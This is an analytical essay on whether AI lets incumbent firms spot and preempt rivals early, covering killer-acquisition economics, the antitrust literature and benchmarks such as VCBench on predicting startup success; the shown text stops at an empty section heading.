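# Does Advanced AI Entrench Incumbents by Detecting Rivals Early?

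## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Advanced AI may help established firms notice future competitors while these are still small. Several writers on technology and competition fear that the firms will then remove these rivals early, and that markets where newcomers used to displace the leaders will keep the same leaders for much longer. The idea combines an old question in economics, how dominant firms keep or lose their position, with a newer one about what software can find in large amounts of data.

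An incumbent is a firm established in a market, with profits that a newcomer could take. A challenger is a new or small firm that could become its competitor, and early detection means noticing a challenger before its threat is widely recognized. Legal scholars use a narrower term, "nascent competitor", which Hemphill and Wu define in *Nascent Competitors* as a firm whose prospective innovation seriously threatens an incumbent. They want antitrust law to protect such firms even when their future importance is uncertain.

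Incumbents have a poor record of detecting rivals early. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Early Warning of New Rivals* gives the example of British retail banking, where four large clearing banks once dominated, with only minor competition from regional banks. Ten years later they had lost the top places and no longer led on prices, service or new products. A tool that reliably identified the next entrant would be very valuable to a market leader.

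### Four links

The claim that AI entrenches incumbents by this route is a chain of four statements:

1. AI finds challengers sooner than the incumbent would have found them without it.
2. The incumbent thereby learns something that others do not know.
3. It can act on that knowledge at a profit.
4. The action keeps challengers from growing.

All four links must hold for the conclusion to follow. If AI flags the same firms that an alert business-development team would have flagged in the same month, it has changed nothing. If every investor and competitor runs a similar model on similar data, the challenger's price may already reflect what the incumbent learns. An incumbent that alone knows early may still find that responding costs more than the challenger would ever have taken from it. Even a profitable purchase may not keep rivals out if five other start-ups are working on the same idea.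 If each link is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 41%.

The action in the chain is preemption, which means moving against a challenger before it competes at scale. An incumbent has four ways to do it:

- It can buy the challenger. When it does so in order to end a project that would compete with its own, economists call the deal a killer acquisition.
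- It can copy the product and offer the copy to the customers it already has.
- It can cut the challenger off from something it depends on, such as data, an app store or a cloud service.
- It can deter the challenger's investors, sometimes by reputation alone. A kill zone is a range of products that investors avoid because they expect a dominant firm to copy or buy whatever appears there.

### From data to deals

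The idea is older than today's AI. In May 2017 The Economist argued in a leader, *The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data*, that the largest technology companies' data gave them a "God's eye view" of their own markets and beyond. It said this data worked as an early-warning system, because the companies could watch a product catch on, then copy it or buy its maker. Its example was WhatsApp, a messaging company with fewer than 60 employees that Facebook bought for $22 billion in 2014. WhatsApp is an odd example of early warning, though, because the price shows that the market had already noticed the company.

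A year later, in 2018, The Economist's *American tech giants are making life tough for startups* reported that investors had begun to talk of a kill zone around the giants. The magazine thought it was likely to last, partly because the giants had the data to identify emerging rivals "faster than ever before". Google could draw on its browser, e-mail, phone software and cloud service, Amazon on its shop and its cloud, and Facebook on what it could see of the apps people used. The article also reported that Facebook copied many of Snap's features after Snap refused a $3 billion offer in 2013, and that a tiny start-up called EasyEmail lost at least one prospective backer around the time that Google announced a similar tool.

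Much of this relies on accounts from founders and investors, who have their own reasons to blame the giants. The article also names firms that had stood up to the giants, including Airbnb, Uber and Slack. The most useful testimony for judging AI comes from Aaron Levie, the head of the file-sharing company Box. He said start-ups once had several years to work on something new before the giants noticed, but by 2018 they had a lead of six to twelve months before the giants caught up. If Levie is right, software that spots challengers sooner can shorten that lead only by months, because the giants spend part of it building a response.

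The Economist also thought the giants were safe because no new technology was in sight that might unseat them. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request, has since removed that reason. It is the leading case in *Coopting Disruption* (Lemley and Wansley, 2025), which the two law professors had drafted by early 2024. The paper gives the fullest account so far of how a dominant firm might deal with challengers early. They published a short version in The New York Times, *How Big Tech Is Killing Innovation* (2024).

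Lemley and Wansley ask why no company displaced Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft in the twenty years before their paper. Each of the five had grown by bringing a disruptive technology to market and displacing earlier leaders. Large firms should be vulnerable to the same thing, because their new products take sales from their old ones, their managers focus on existing customers, and a single executive can veto an idea from inside the firm.

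A founder outside the firm can seek money from many venture capital funds, and one turned down by nine funds can still get money from a tenth. These funds buy shares in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. The start-up then raises a new round every 12 to 24 months, and its backers want their money out within about five to seven years through an "exit", which is either a stock-market listing or a sale to a larger company. Sale has become the usual route, so a challenger's own investors often hope that an incumbent will buy it.

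Lemley and Wansley imagine an executive at one of the tech giants whose job is to stop newcomers from displacing it. The executive would find out which companies could develop a disruptive technology and use partnerships or investments to steer them in other directions. The executive would then keep critical resources from them, and then ask the government for rules that newcomers would struggle to afford to follow. If a threat emerged anyway, the executive would buy it. Lemley and Wansley call this cooption, and they believe the giants already practise it. For instance, leaked documents show that Facebook cut off a start-up called MessageMe from Facebook's user data once MessageMe had grown large enough to look like a competitor.

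In this account, the giants detect rivals through investment and personal contact. All five invest in start-ups. Alphabet's fund, GV, manages more than $8 billion, and Microsoft's, M12, made about 285 investments between 2016 and early 2024. Founders pitch to these funds, and investors customarily don't sign confidentiality agreements. A giant can therefore learn about a start-up's team, technology, plans and early sales, and ask who its competitors are, without investing anything. If it does invest, it may get a director or observer on the board, who hears regularly about finances, hires and technical progress. It may also learn that another start-up is the real threat. Independent venture funds help the giants too, because much of their profit depends on selling a handful of start-ups at very high prices, which only a few companies can pay.

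This knowledge is private, unlike a start-up's website or job advertisements, and the giants had it before anyone had a capable language model. AI might get more out of it by reading every pitch and board paper together. An incumbent with no venture arm would have little such knowledge to give the model.

Lemley and Wansley have better evidence that the giants learn about start-ups early than that they have a strategy of coopting them. They concede that cooption is hard to observe, because a company with no such strategy would also invest in start-ups, guard its data and buy promising teams. They also accept four more familiar reasons for the giants' long dominance: the giants' services grow more valuable as more people join, and the giants favour their own products on their own platforms, pay to be the default choice on other companies' devices, and copy competitors. Those reasons could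 keep incumbents on top even if early detection contributed nothing.

They argue that copying often fails. Google+ never dislodged Facebook, and Apple's streaming service did not stop Spotify from dominating music streaming. From this they infer that when a giant buys a company whose product it could easily have copied, and it is not simply after the engineers, it is probably worried about what the company would become. This inference depends on the premise that copying was easy, and their own list of failed copies counts against that premise.

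Their AI example is better evidence of incumbents buying rivals than of incumbents detecting them early. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for $650 million in 2014. Facebook had offered more but would not accept the founders' conditions on military use and independent oversight. A rich incumbent did buy a possible challenger, but both bidders knew about DeepMind, so private knowledge, the second link of the chain, played no visible part.

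### AI as the lookout

None of these accounts has AI itself looking for rivals. That step appears in an online discussion of L Rudolf L's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, posted in late December 2024. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) L Rudolf L argues that AI able to replace human labour will make it much easier to buy results with money. At present, it is hard to buy talent with money. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, but still fell far behind. With AI workers, anyone who can pay for the computing can run as many copies as they like.

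The claim appears in its modern form in a reply to a reader's objection. The reader argued that big companies do not reliably beat upstarts even now, despite having far more talent and capital. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and owned DeepMind, yet the reader judged it to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The reply was that if software engineering were very cheap, Google could monitor the web for any company that earns revenue from software, "instantly clone the functionality" and sell the result through its existing products and distribution. At the time of the exchange, even keeping watch on all the developing start-ups would have taken too much scarce staff time.

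L Rudolf L, who wrote the essay, also wrote the reply, which appears in *All of L Rudolf L's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's list of that user's contributions. In it, L Rudolf L acknowledges that Google might be too bureaucratic ever to do this, in which case some other firm would take up the strategy, and that the argument might have a "crack" somewhere.

The scenario is a few lines long and offers no data, but it is more specific than it looks. A company that already earns revenue is visible, so Google would need no private knowledge to find it. Google's advantage would be distribution, meaning an existing route to very large numbers of customers. Start-ups usually hope to build such a route before the incumbent can build the product, and cheap engineering takes away the time to do it. If events went that way, incumbents would be entrenched mainly by their distribution, and detecting rivals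 would be an easy first step. Cheap engineering also helps start-ups. L Rudolf L grants in the essay that current AI tools have made it easier to start a company with a small team, which means more challengers for incumbents to watch and copy.

### Ordinary markets and the makers of AI

Whether AI helps a software giant or a drug company hold its market for longer is a separate question from whether it concentrates power among the companies that make it, and the answers may differ. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. Other businesses pay to use these models in their own software through an interface called an API. Lemley and Wansley's paper describes OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups with which the giants had built close ties, but they are incumbents to the firms that now build on their models.

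An ordinary incumbent faces hundreds of small firms, nearly all of them harmless, so an AI that could pick out the real threats would give it new information. A would-be frontier AI developer is harder to overlook because it has to gather computing power, a great deal of money and highly paid researchers, so early detection may add little there. However, an established frontier developer handles its customers' requests through its API, and could in principle see which uses are growing before anyone outside does. Few ordinary incumbents can see this much of the businesses that might one day compete with them.

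The stakes also differ. When a software company becomes entrenched, its customers pay more and miss out on products that never get built. A frontier developer that nobody can catch could carry its lead into many markets at once, and into areas such as defence and government, where the usual competition-law remedies have less reach. Even a small effect of early detection among frontier developers could therefore matter more than a large one in the market for payroll software.

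## How does learning of a rival earlier give an incumbent an advantage?

Learning of a rival early helps an incumbent only if it can then do something that would cost more or work less well later. Suppose a firm with a market to itself earns 100, two competing firms earn 35 each, and three earn 20 each. Total profit falls from 100 to 70 to 60 as firms enter, because competition lowers prices. These numbers are illustrative, but the standard textbook model, in which firms sell identical goods and choose how much to produce, gives similar profits per firm of 100, 44 and 25.

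### What it is worth to keep a rival out

An incumbent gains less from a new product than a newcomer does. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed this for an invention that lowers production costs. If the saving is large enough, an outside inventor earns the full monopoly profit from the new method. An existing monopolist would earn the same profit but lose its old one, so it gains only the difference. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose the monopolist in the example would earn 110 if it sold the newcomer's product alongside its own. That is 10 more than it earns now, while the newcomer would earn 35 from the product. If finishing the product costs 20, only the newcomer will finish it.

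Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market, so it kept its existing profit if it did not. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added the threat of entry. If the monopolist earns 100 alone and 35 after a newcomer enters, keeping the newcomer out is worth 65 to it, while entry is worth only 35 to the newcomer. An incumbent will therefore pay more to keep a rival out than the rival would earn by entering, because competition lowers total profit. This is called the efficiency effect. Buying out the newcomer at any price between 35 and 65 leaves both sides better off.

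*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) combines the two effects in one model. If the newcomer still has to spend 20, it expects to make 15 on its own, so the monopolist can buy it for 15. The monopolist then keeps 75 if it finishes the product (110 less 20 less 15) and 85 if it shelves it. If it never buys the newcomer, it keeps 35. The efficiency effect makes the purchase worthwhile, and the replacement effect makes shelving more profitable than finishing. The incentive to shelve the product requires some overlap between the two firms' products and a real cost of development. It weakens with more competitors, because the new product then takes sales from many firms.

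The argument so far does not depend on when the incumbent learns of a rival. Timing does matter in Gilbert and Newbery's own setting, a patent race that the monopolist can win by outspending rivals who are better at research. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, replied that the monopolist can win this way only if firms cannot sell patents afterwards. If they can, the more efficient newcomer always wins the race. One firm then buys the other's patent, and the incumbent is no more likely than the newcomer to be the buyer. An incumbent that can buy the winner has less need to spot it in advance.

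The value of a head start also depends on how research leads to discoveries. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts two kinds of model. Where research involves no luck, as in Gilbert and Newbery's model, an arbitrarily small lead is enough to shut a rival out. Where past research has no effect on today's chance of a discovery, nobody can pull ahead and preemption is impossible. A month's warning could therefore let an incumbent keep the whole market in the first case and make no difference in the second.

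### Why an early purchase is no bargain in itself

Young start-ups are cheap mainly because they will probably fail. To see how this affects the price, I ignore development costs for now and, like Cunningham and colleagues, assume that owners will sell for whatever they expect to earn by staying independent.

A start-up with a 2% chance of becoming the second firm in the market expects to earn 2% of 35, so it costs 0.7. The incumbent would have to buy fifty of them to remove one rival on average, for a total of 35. A start-up with a 50% chance costs 17.5, and the incumbent would have to buy two, again for a total of 35. If it waited until a start-up had certainly succeeded, it would pay 35 for that one. In each case, removing a rival costs the incumbent 35 and saves it 65.

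Suppose instead that the incumbent has a private signal, perhaps from software that searches job advertisements and customer reviews. Of the firms it flags, 10% succeed, but the market prices them as if 2% will. The incumbent pays 0.7 for each and must buy ten, on average, to remove one rival, at a cost of 7. If everyone has the same signal, the price rises to 3.5 and the cost per rival removed goes back to 35.

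| Situation | Chance the market believes | True chance | Price | Cost per rival removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, no private signal | 2% | 2% | 0.7 | 35 |
| Late, no private signal | 50% | 50% | 17.5 | 35 |
| Early, private signal | 2% | 10% | 0.7 | 7 |
| Early, signal that everyone has | 10% | 10% | 3.5 | 35 |

The cost per rival removed is 35 times the market's estimate of a startup's chance of becoming a rival, divided by the true chance. Learning of a rival earlier therefore helps the incumbent only if it then knows more than the seller and its investors. If every venture fund can buy the same detection software, the software gives the incumbent no discount, however accurate it is.

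Private knowledge is also hard to use without giving it away. Arrow noted that information often lets people make larger profits, but that using it productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part". For example, if founders know that the incumbent bids only for firms it has flagged, they will infer from a takeover offer that their chance is 10% and ask for 3.5. The incumbent keeps its discount only if founders can't easily infer this from its offers, for instance because it also buys many small companies for their engineers.

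Founders may also be wrong about their own prospects. *Killing Innovation?*, a law article sceptical of tougher merger review, points out that buyer and seller may value a project differently because of information gaps and psychological errors. If the founders of a flagged firm believe their chance of success is 20% when it is really 10%, they will want 7 to sell. The incumbent would then pay 70 per rival removed, more than the 65 it would save, so there is no deal.

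In many negotiations, the seller knows more than the buyer. *Shelving or developing?* (Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino, 2020) assumes that a start-up and its investors know its finances while the incumbent can only guess, because no start-up will open its books before the two sides have agreed a price. The 2022 version of the paper gives the example of Excite, a large search company that Google approached about being acquired in 1999, when Google was small and new. Excite was unsure whether Google could grow on its own, and declined. It had learned of its rival about as early as an incumbent could hope to, but it misjudged the offer.

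An incumbent may know better than anyone else where it is vulnerable. Hemphill and Wu describe how Microsoft identified the Netscape browser and Sun's Java programming language as threats to Windows in the 1990s, although neither was then a substitute for Windows. An incumbent can also pay less for a start-up that doesn't realize whom it threatens. Such a start-up will sell for what it expects to earn alone, which is 35 per rival removed, while one that does realize may hold out for close to 65.

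### Gains that need no secret

Moving early still has some advantages when everyone has the same information. One is that small deals escape review. If each unit in the example stands for $10 million, the start-up with a 2% chance costs $7 million and the one with a 50% chance costs $175 million. Firms must report a merger to the competition authorities only if its size exceeds a notification threshold, and $7 million is far below the American threshold. If the authorities blocked every purchase of a proven rival but never reviewed the small deals, the incumbent would still make its profit of 30 by buying fifty unproven start-ups, and would make nothing by waiting.

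Small deals of this kind are common. The US Federal Trade Commission studied acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, cite its findings that about 65% of the deals cost less than $25 million, almost half of the start-ups were under five years old, and more than half had fewer than ten employees. The study excluded deals that the companies did report, so it doesn't show how typical these are of all their purchases. It also doesn't show how many of the start-ups were possible rivals. Cunningham and colleagues have more direct evidence from the drug industry, where purchases of overlapping projects cluster just below the reporting threshold.

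Legal rules can make incumbents move sooner. Hemphill and Wu warn that if enforcers had to prove that a start-up would probably have become a full rival, threatened incumbents would have a reason to speed up their plans, because nobody could prove this about a firm with only a 2% chance of becoming one. Hemphill's *Uncertain Harms* suggests instead multiplying a large but unlikely harm by its probability, so that a 20% chance of a billion-dollar loss to consumers counts as $200 million.

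Hemphill and Wu also treat overpaying for a start-up as a sign that the buyer wants to remove a competitor. An incumbent with a private signal would not leave this sign, because it would pay 0.7, the same as a buyer with no product to protect.

Copying differs from buying a start-up because the incumbent pays the start-up nothing. Suppose that a copy costs 4 to build and ends the start-up's chances if it comes out before customers have settled on the start-up's product. Against a start-up with a 2% chance, the copy saves the incumbent 2% of 65, or 1.3, so it isn't worth building, but against one with a 10% chance it saves 6.5, so it is. The signal doesn't have to be private, because copying has no market price, but it has to be right and arrive in time. Once customers have moved their files and contacts into the new product, the same copy may win back very few of them, as happened when Google+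 failed to dislodge Facebook.

If AI made engineering cheaper and cut the cost of a copy from 4 to 1 in this calculation, the incumbent could profitably copy every start-up with a 2% chance and would no longer need a signal to choose among them. This is close to the cloning scenario L Rudolf L described.

Early founders also have less money to fall back on if they refuse an offer. A founder whose whole wealth is in the company may prefer a certain $5 million to a 2% chance of $350 million, which is worth $7 million on average. The incumbent then pays $25 million per rival removed instead of $35 million. Founders accept this discount because, as Arrow argued, inventors can't insure themselves against failure. Venture funds spread their bets over many companies and have less reason to accept it, so the discount is probably largest before they invest.

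A founder who can't raise any money will sell for even less, but the incumbent may gain nothing by buying the start-up, because one that nobody will fund would not have become a rival.

### Buying now or waiting for the winners

In Fumagalli and colleagues' model, an incumbent can bid for a start-up before it raises money or wait until its product works. When it bids early, the incumbent doesn't know whether the start-up will find funding. Only start-ups that can't get funding will accept a low early bid. To buy the others too, the incumbent has to bid high, and it then overpays for some that would have failed anyway.

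If the competition authority allows every deal, an incumbent that wants to sell the new product itself will bid low early on, let the funded start-ups develop their products with their investors' money, and buy the ones that succeed. It gains nothing by paying a high price early, no matter how good its information about the market is.

An incumbent that wants to shelve the product has more reason to hurry, because an unfinished project is cheaper by the amount its owners still have to spend. Take the product that costs 20 to finish, and assume it is sure to work. If the monopolist buys the start-up early for 15 and shelves the product, it keeps 85. If it waits, it pays 35 for a finished product, earns 110 from selling both, and keeps 75. But if the start-up never finds the money, the monopolist keeps 100 by doing nothing. With these numbers, the condition that Fumagalli and colleagues derive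 implies that the monopolist should wait if the start-up is more than 40% likely to go unfunded. Many very young start-ups are in that position, so even an incumbent that wants to shelve their products may do best to wait.

Merger policy can reverse this. If the authority blocks purchases of proven rivals but allows early purchases, the incumbent has only one chance to buy, so it will pay the high price early more often. Fumagalli and colleagues find that this combination is always worse for society than being strict at both stages. Notification thresholds push policy towards this combination, because they exempt the purchase of a start-up from review until the start-up becomes valuable.

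Fumagalli and colleagues propose blocking early takeovers at high prices, since a high price suggests that the start-up could have succeeded alone. In the 2022 version, they also reverse the usual information gap, so that the incumbent knows whether the start-up can succeed and the start-up doesn't, as would happen with good AI detection. Blocking high-priced takeovers is still generally the best policy in this case, but it can no longer ensure that incumbents buy only start-ups that would have failed without them.

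Start-ups also respond to the prospect of a sale. The same version summarizes a 2009 model by Pehr-Johan Norbäck and Lars Persson, in which a start-up that expects an incumbent to buy it late invests more than the incumbents would like, so an incumbent buys it early to prevent that. In this model, the incumbent doesn't need to know anything the start-up doesn't.

### When there is more than one incumbent

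Most markets have several established firms, which weakens the case for buying rivals out. Suppose that two incumbents earn 35 each and a third firm's entry would cut each incumbent's profit to 20. Removing the newcomer is then worth 15 to each incumbent, but the newcomer would earn 20 by entering and won't sell for less. Together the incumbents would gain 30 from a purchase that costs 20, yet neither will make it alone, because the other would get half of the benefit as a free rider. An agreement to share the cost would invite a cartel investigation. The result is the same with the textbook figures, because each incumbent would save about 19 and the newcomer would want 25.

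A private signal can solve the problem for the incumbents. If the market thinks a start-up has a 2% chance of becoming the third firm, it costs 0.4. If one incumbent knows privately that the true chance is 10%, it pays an average of 4 per rival removed and gains 15, so it profits even if it buys the start-up alone. This holds whenever the market's estimate is less than three quarters of the true chance. A monopolist would have bought the start-up even without the signal, at a smaller profit. With two incumbents, the signal can make a purchase profitable that neither would otherwise have made. Private detection may therefore change behaviour more in markets with a few leaders than in markets with one.

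Cunningham and colleagues think free-riding matters less. In their version with several possible buyers, each hopes that another will pay for the start-up, yet the chance that somebody buys it rises with the number of possible buyers. Their result differs because of the profits they assume. In their main model, firms with distinct products compete on price, and buying the start-up is normally profitable even for an incumbent acting alone. They acknowledge that it may not be profitable when firms compete by choosing quantities, especially if there are many incumbents with similar products.

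An incumbent may also hurry to buy a start-up because another incumbent could buy it first. Tarsalewska (2013), in *Acquisitive Investment, Costly Financing and Competition under Uncertainty*, finds that a bidder who fears being beaten to a purchase is more likely to buy at an early stage of development. Benkert and colleagues show that this fear can lead a firm to buy early even when the start-up competes with neither bidder. In their model, two rival firms could use a start-up's staff, and one of them hears of the start-up first. That firm may buy it even if it would use the staff badly, because the other firm might use them well and become a stronger competitor. If the start-up's value lay in a patent, the buyer could license it to the firm that can use it best, but it can't license staff.

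The buyer gains this advantage only if it knows something before its competitor does, though the seller may know everything. Benkert and colleagues expect their model to fit young and little-known start-ups best, since firms are likely to hear of them at different times. Detection software that alerted both firms on the same day would remove the buyer's head start.

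## Can AI pick out future rivals while they are still small?

To detect a rival early, an incumbent has to find new firms, judge which of them would compete with its products, and predict which of those will succeed. AI finds new firms cheaply and on a large scale. It judges product overlap fairly well in drug development, the field with the best evidence. Predicting success is much harder, and most start-ups that a model flags as future winners are likely to fail.

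### Finding new firms

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses what to search for, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Artificial Intelligence In Patent And Market Intelligence* (2025) describes a system in which a language model extracts technical solutions from patents. One agent then searches for companies with similar solutions, another looks for related products already on sale, and another compiles the list of competitors. The agents in *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) also fetch company filings from the Greek business registry. If the registry has nothing on a firm, the system searches commercial databases and reports a gap instead of letting the model invent an answer.

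Agents that read the web can find firms that the standard databases lack. Product Hunt is a website where people launch new products and other users vote on them. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) tried to match its launches to Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies and their funding, and found no matching record for about 80% of the launches with a working website. Many of these were probably side projects, and a match counted only if the web addresses agreed, so Crunchbase lacks a smaller share of the real companies. Even so, an agent that checked every launch would find many products that a database subscriber would miss.

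### Judging which firms overlap

The easiest way to look for overlap is to compare product descriptions. Software can count the words that two descriptions share, or turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system that Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager, uses to screen start-ups. It compares each applicant with the fund's past deals on seven points, including sector, stage, location and the words in the business summary. Tang and Carson did not test how well this works. Such a comparison can rate two firms as similar because they share a city and sector, even if they sell different things. It can also miss competitors that describe the same product in different words.

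A language model can instead read the evidence on each firm and judge whether it is a rival. The most detailed test is *LLM-Based Agents for Competitive Landscape Mapping in Drug Asset Due Diligence* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova et al., 2025), from Bioptic.io, a company that sells a tool for finding competing drugs. The company gave its agent 50 diseases and compared its answers with lists from a biotech venture fund's memos. The agent found 83% of the listed competitors, against 65% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 60% for Perplexity Labs. A second model, which checked the candidates, accepted 85.7% of the real competitors, and 90.4% of the drugs it accepted were real competitors.

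The vendor designed this test and ran it on its own product, so the lead over other products is best read as marketing. The test also provides little evidence about early detection. OpenAI's o3-pro found 67% of the competitors without web access, so most were already well enough known to be in its training data, and the checking model accepts a drug only if there is evidence of trials or documented laboratory work. The tool clearly saves time, since the fund's analysts completed a competitor analysis in about three hours that used to take two and a half days. It also seems to find obscure competitors. Agents that searched repeatedly maintained their performance on the hardest diseases, where models without web access performed poorly, and the analysts confirmed some drugs that their own lists had missed.

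Drugs are an easy case because developers name the disease they are treating and usually register their trials. Software is harder because a start-up can change its product in a month. The most dangerous rivals may also start with products unlike the incumbent's. For example, comparing product descriptions would have shown little overlap between Netscape's browser and Windows.

### Predicting which will succeed

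*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is the main public test of whether language models can pick successful start-ups. It contains profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. Each profile gives the founder's industry, education, past jobs and any earlier companies the founder sold or listed on a stock market, but nothing from after the new company began.

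A founder counts as a success if their company was sold or listed at a value above $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. A founder counts as a failure if their company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and, within eight years, had no sale, listing or substantial further funding. Of the founders, 810 (9%) succeeded.

To test prediction rather than recall, Chen and colleagues removed names, places and dates from the founders' profiles and replaced universities with their world rankings. They asked a model with web search to identify 300 of the successful founders. It named 77% of them from lightly edited profiles and 15% from the final versions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was right about 45.8% of the founders it flagged from the lightly edited profiles, but only 29.1% from the final ones. The researchers suspect that most of this difference came from the model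 recognizing people. Other tests of start-up prediction face the same problem. *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025) reports its main results with the old GPT-3.5-turbo because newer models may have seen the outcomes in training.

Precision is the share of flagged founders who succeeded, and recall is the share of successful founders whom the model flagged. The nine models balanced the two very differently. DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 59.1% but a recall of only 3.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 69.1% and a precision of 12.6%. GPT-4o had the best combined score, which weights precision twice as heavily as recall, with a precision of 29.1% and a recall of 16.2%.

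Chen and colleagues conclude that several models outperform expert investors. By their definition, about 1.9% of start-ups in the market at large succeed, compared with 3.2% of those backed by Y Combinator, a programme that funds start-ups in batches, and 5.6% of those backed by top venture firms. However, investors also have to persuade founders to accept their money, which the models did not have to do. The models also worked on a sample in which 9% succeed, a much higher rate than in the market at large.

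### Why most flags are wrong

Precision, the share of flagged founders who succeed, falls when successes are rarer, even if the model is just as good at telling successes from failures. In VCBench, GPT-4o flagged about 450 founders, of whom about 130 succeeded. The other 320 or so were 3.9% of the 8,190 founders who failed.

Chen and colleagues estimate that about 45,000 American start-ups raised more than $100,000 in the years they cover. If 1.9% succeed, 855 succeed and 44,145 fail. At its error rates from the test, GPT-4o would flag about 1,860 start-ups. About 140 of these would succeed, and it would miss about 715 other successes. Its precision would be 7.4%, which is better than the top venture firms' 5.6% but far below the 29.1% it achieved in the test. The last column of the table shows the results of the same conversion for all nine models.

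| Model | Precision in VCBench | Recall | Precision if 1.9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 8% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 48.6% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 22% |

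The most cautious models have the highest precision, but they miss more than 95% of the successes. DeepSeek-V3's precision is also based on only about 40 flags.

Ignoring this conversion can make a model look better than it is. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) reports that a simple statistical model with a precision of 25.1% on VCBench is roughly 13 times better than the average venture fund. That figure seems to come from dividing the model's precision on a sample with 9% successes by the real market's 1.9% success rate. If the sample also had 1.9% successes, the model's precision would be about 6%, or three times the average.

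An incumbent faces a harder problem than an investor, because most successful start-ups are no threat to it. Suppose one successful start-up in 19 would compete with a given incumbent. Then 45 of the 45,000 start-ups, or one in 1,000, would be threats. GPT-4o would flag about seven of them, along with about 1,850 that are not threats, so about one flag in 255 would be right.

The incumbent can improve its list by first checking which start-ups are in its own market. If it could identify them perfectly, 1.9% of those start-ups would succeed, and about one flag in 13 would be right. Doing this check well would therefore improve the list far more than switching from GPT-4o to any other model in the table.

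A list of likely rivals that is wrong 12 times out of 13 can still be worth having if nobody else has it. In the earlier example, removing a rival cost the incumbent 35 when it knew no more than the market. If the market puts a start-up's chance of success at 1.9% but the flagged firms succeed 7.4% of the time, the cost falls to about 9. A copy that costs 4 to build would save 4.8 on average, so it would barely be worth building. If only one flag in 255 were right, the copy would save about 0.3 on average, and the incumbent should not build it.

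### Later results on founder profiles

Results on VCBench have since improved only modestly. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) gives 36.6% as the best combined score on the public leaderboard in April 2026. *From Ideas to Actions* (September 2026) gives the same best score, with GPT-4o still ahead of the other general-purpose models at 25.7%. The leading system comes from Vela Research, where several of VCBench's authors work. The leaderboard may not include the strongest models of late 2026, so it may not show how well they would do.

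Ihlamur ran more than 120 experiments on the profiles. On the half of the data that the organizers keep private, the final model found 73 of 405 successes and wrongly flagged 151 failures. Founders who had already sold or listed one company succeeded 22.8% of the time, rising to 60% for those who had done so twice. But 84% of the successful founders had never sold or listed a company, and they looked like the failures on every measure Ihlamur tried. Asking a language model to read the profiles as prose did not improve the predictions. Ihlamur concludes that models using career data can reach a combined score of only about 30%. Two systems on the leaderboard score higher, so this limit is not exact, but the slow progress suggests that some limit exists.

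Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, had GPT-5.2 write rules such as "has sold or listed a company before" and combined the useful ones. They report a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 16.3%. They chose which rules to keep using the same 4,500 founders on which they measured these results, so the figures probably overstate how well the rules work.

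*From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Vela Research and a student at Oxford, makes the most striking claim. It reports that about four in five of the founders its method flagged succeeded, about ten times the base rate, and that the method found 36% of all the founders who succeeded. It also reports predicting the total money a start-up would raise to within 4%. No investor comes close to that accuracy, which suggests that some of the data came from after the start-ups had succeeded. Until someone repeats the result on new companies, it is weak evidence of what an incumbent could do.

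### What founder profiles leave out

Profiles written before a company exists can't show whether anyone wants its product. Ihlamur notes that they omit the quality of the idea, the timing, the rest of the team, the investors' connections and the state of the economy. An incumbent watching an operating company could also see its customers, revenue and hiring. VCBench scores therefore understate what a detection system with that data could do.

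As a made-up example, suppose that fast growth in usage is 20 times as common among future successes as among failures, whatever the founder's profile. Among start-ups in the incumbent's own market, about 62% of those with both a GPT-4o flag and fast growth would succeed, up from 7.4% with the flag alone. Recall would fall, because the incumbent would also miss flagged successes that lacked fast growth. It would also have to wait for the growth to appear, and by then investors might have noticed it too, unless the usage data were private. Companies whose platforms carry other firms' products, including frontier AI developers, may hold such data.

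Public signs of interest help less. Ihlamur and colleagues used votes, comments and rankings from 67,292 featured Product Hunt launches to predict which companies would raise a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture funding, within 18 months. Only 0.78% of the launches led to one. Their best model ranked launches 4.7 times better than chance. They also gave three Gemini models the same numbers without product names or descriptions. All three did worse than a simple statistical method, and the most capable one did worst.

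### Funds that use such tools

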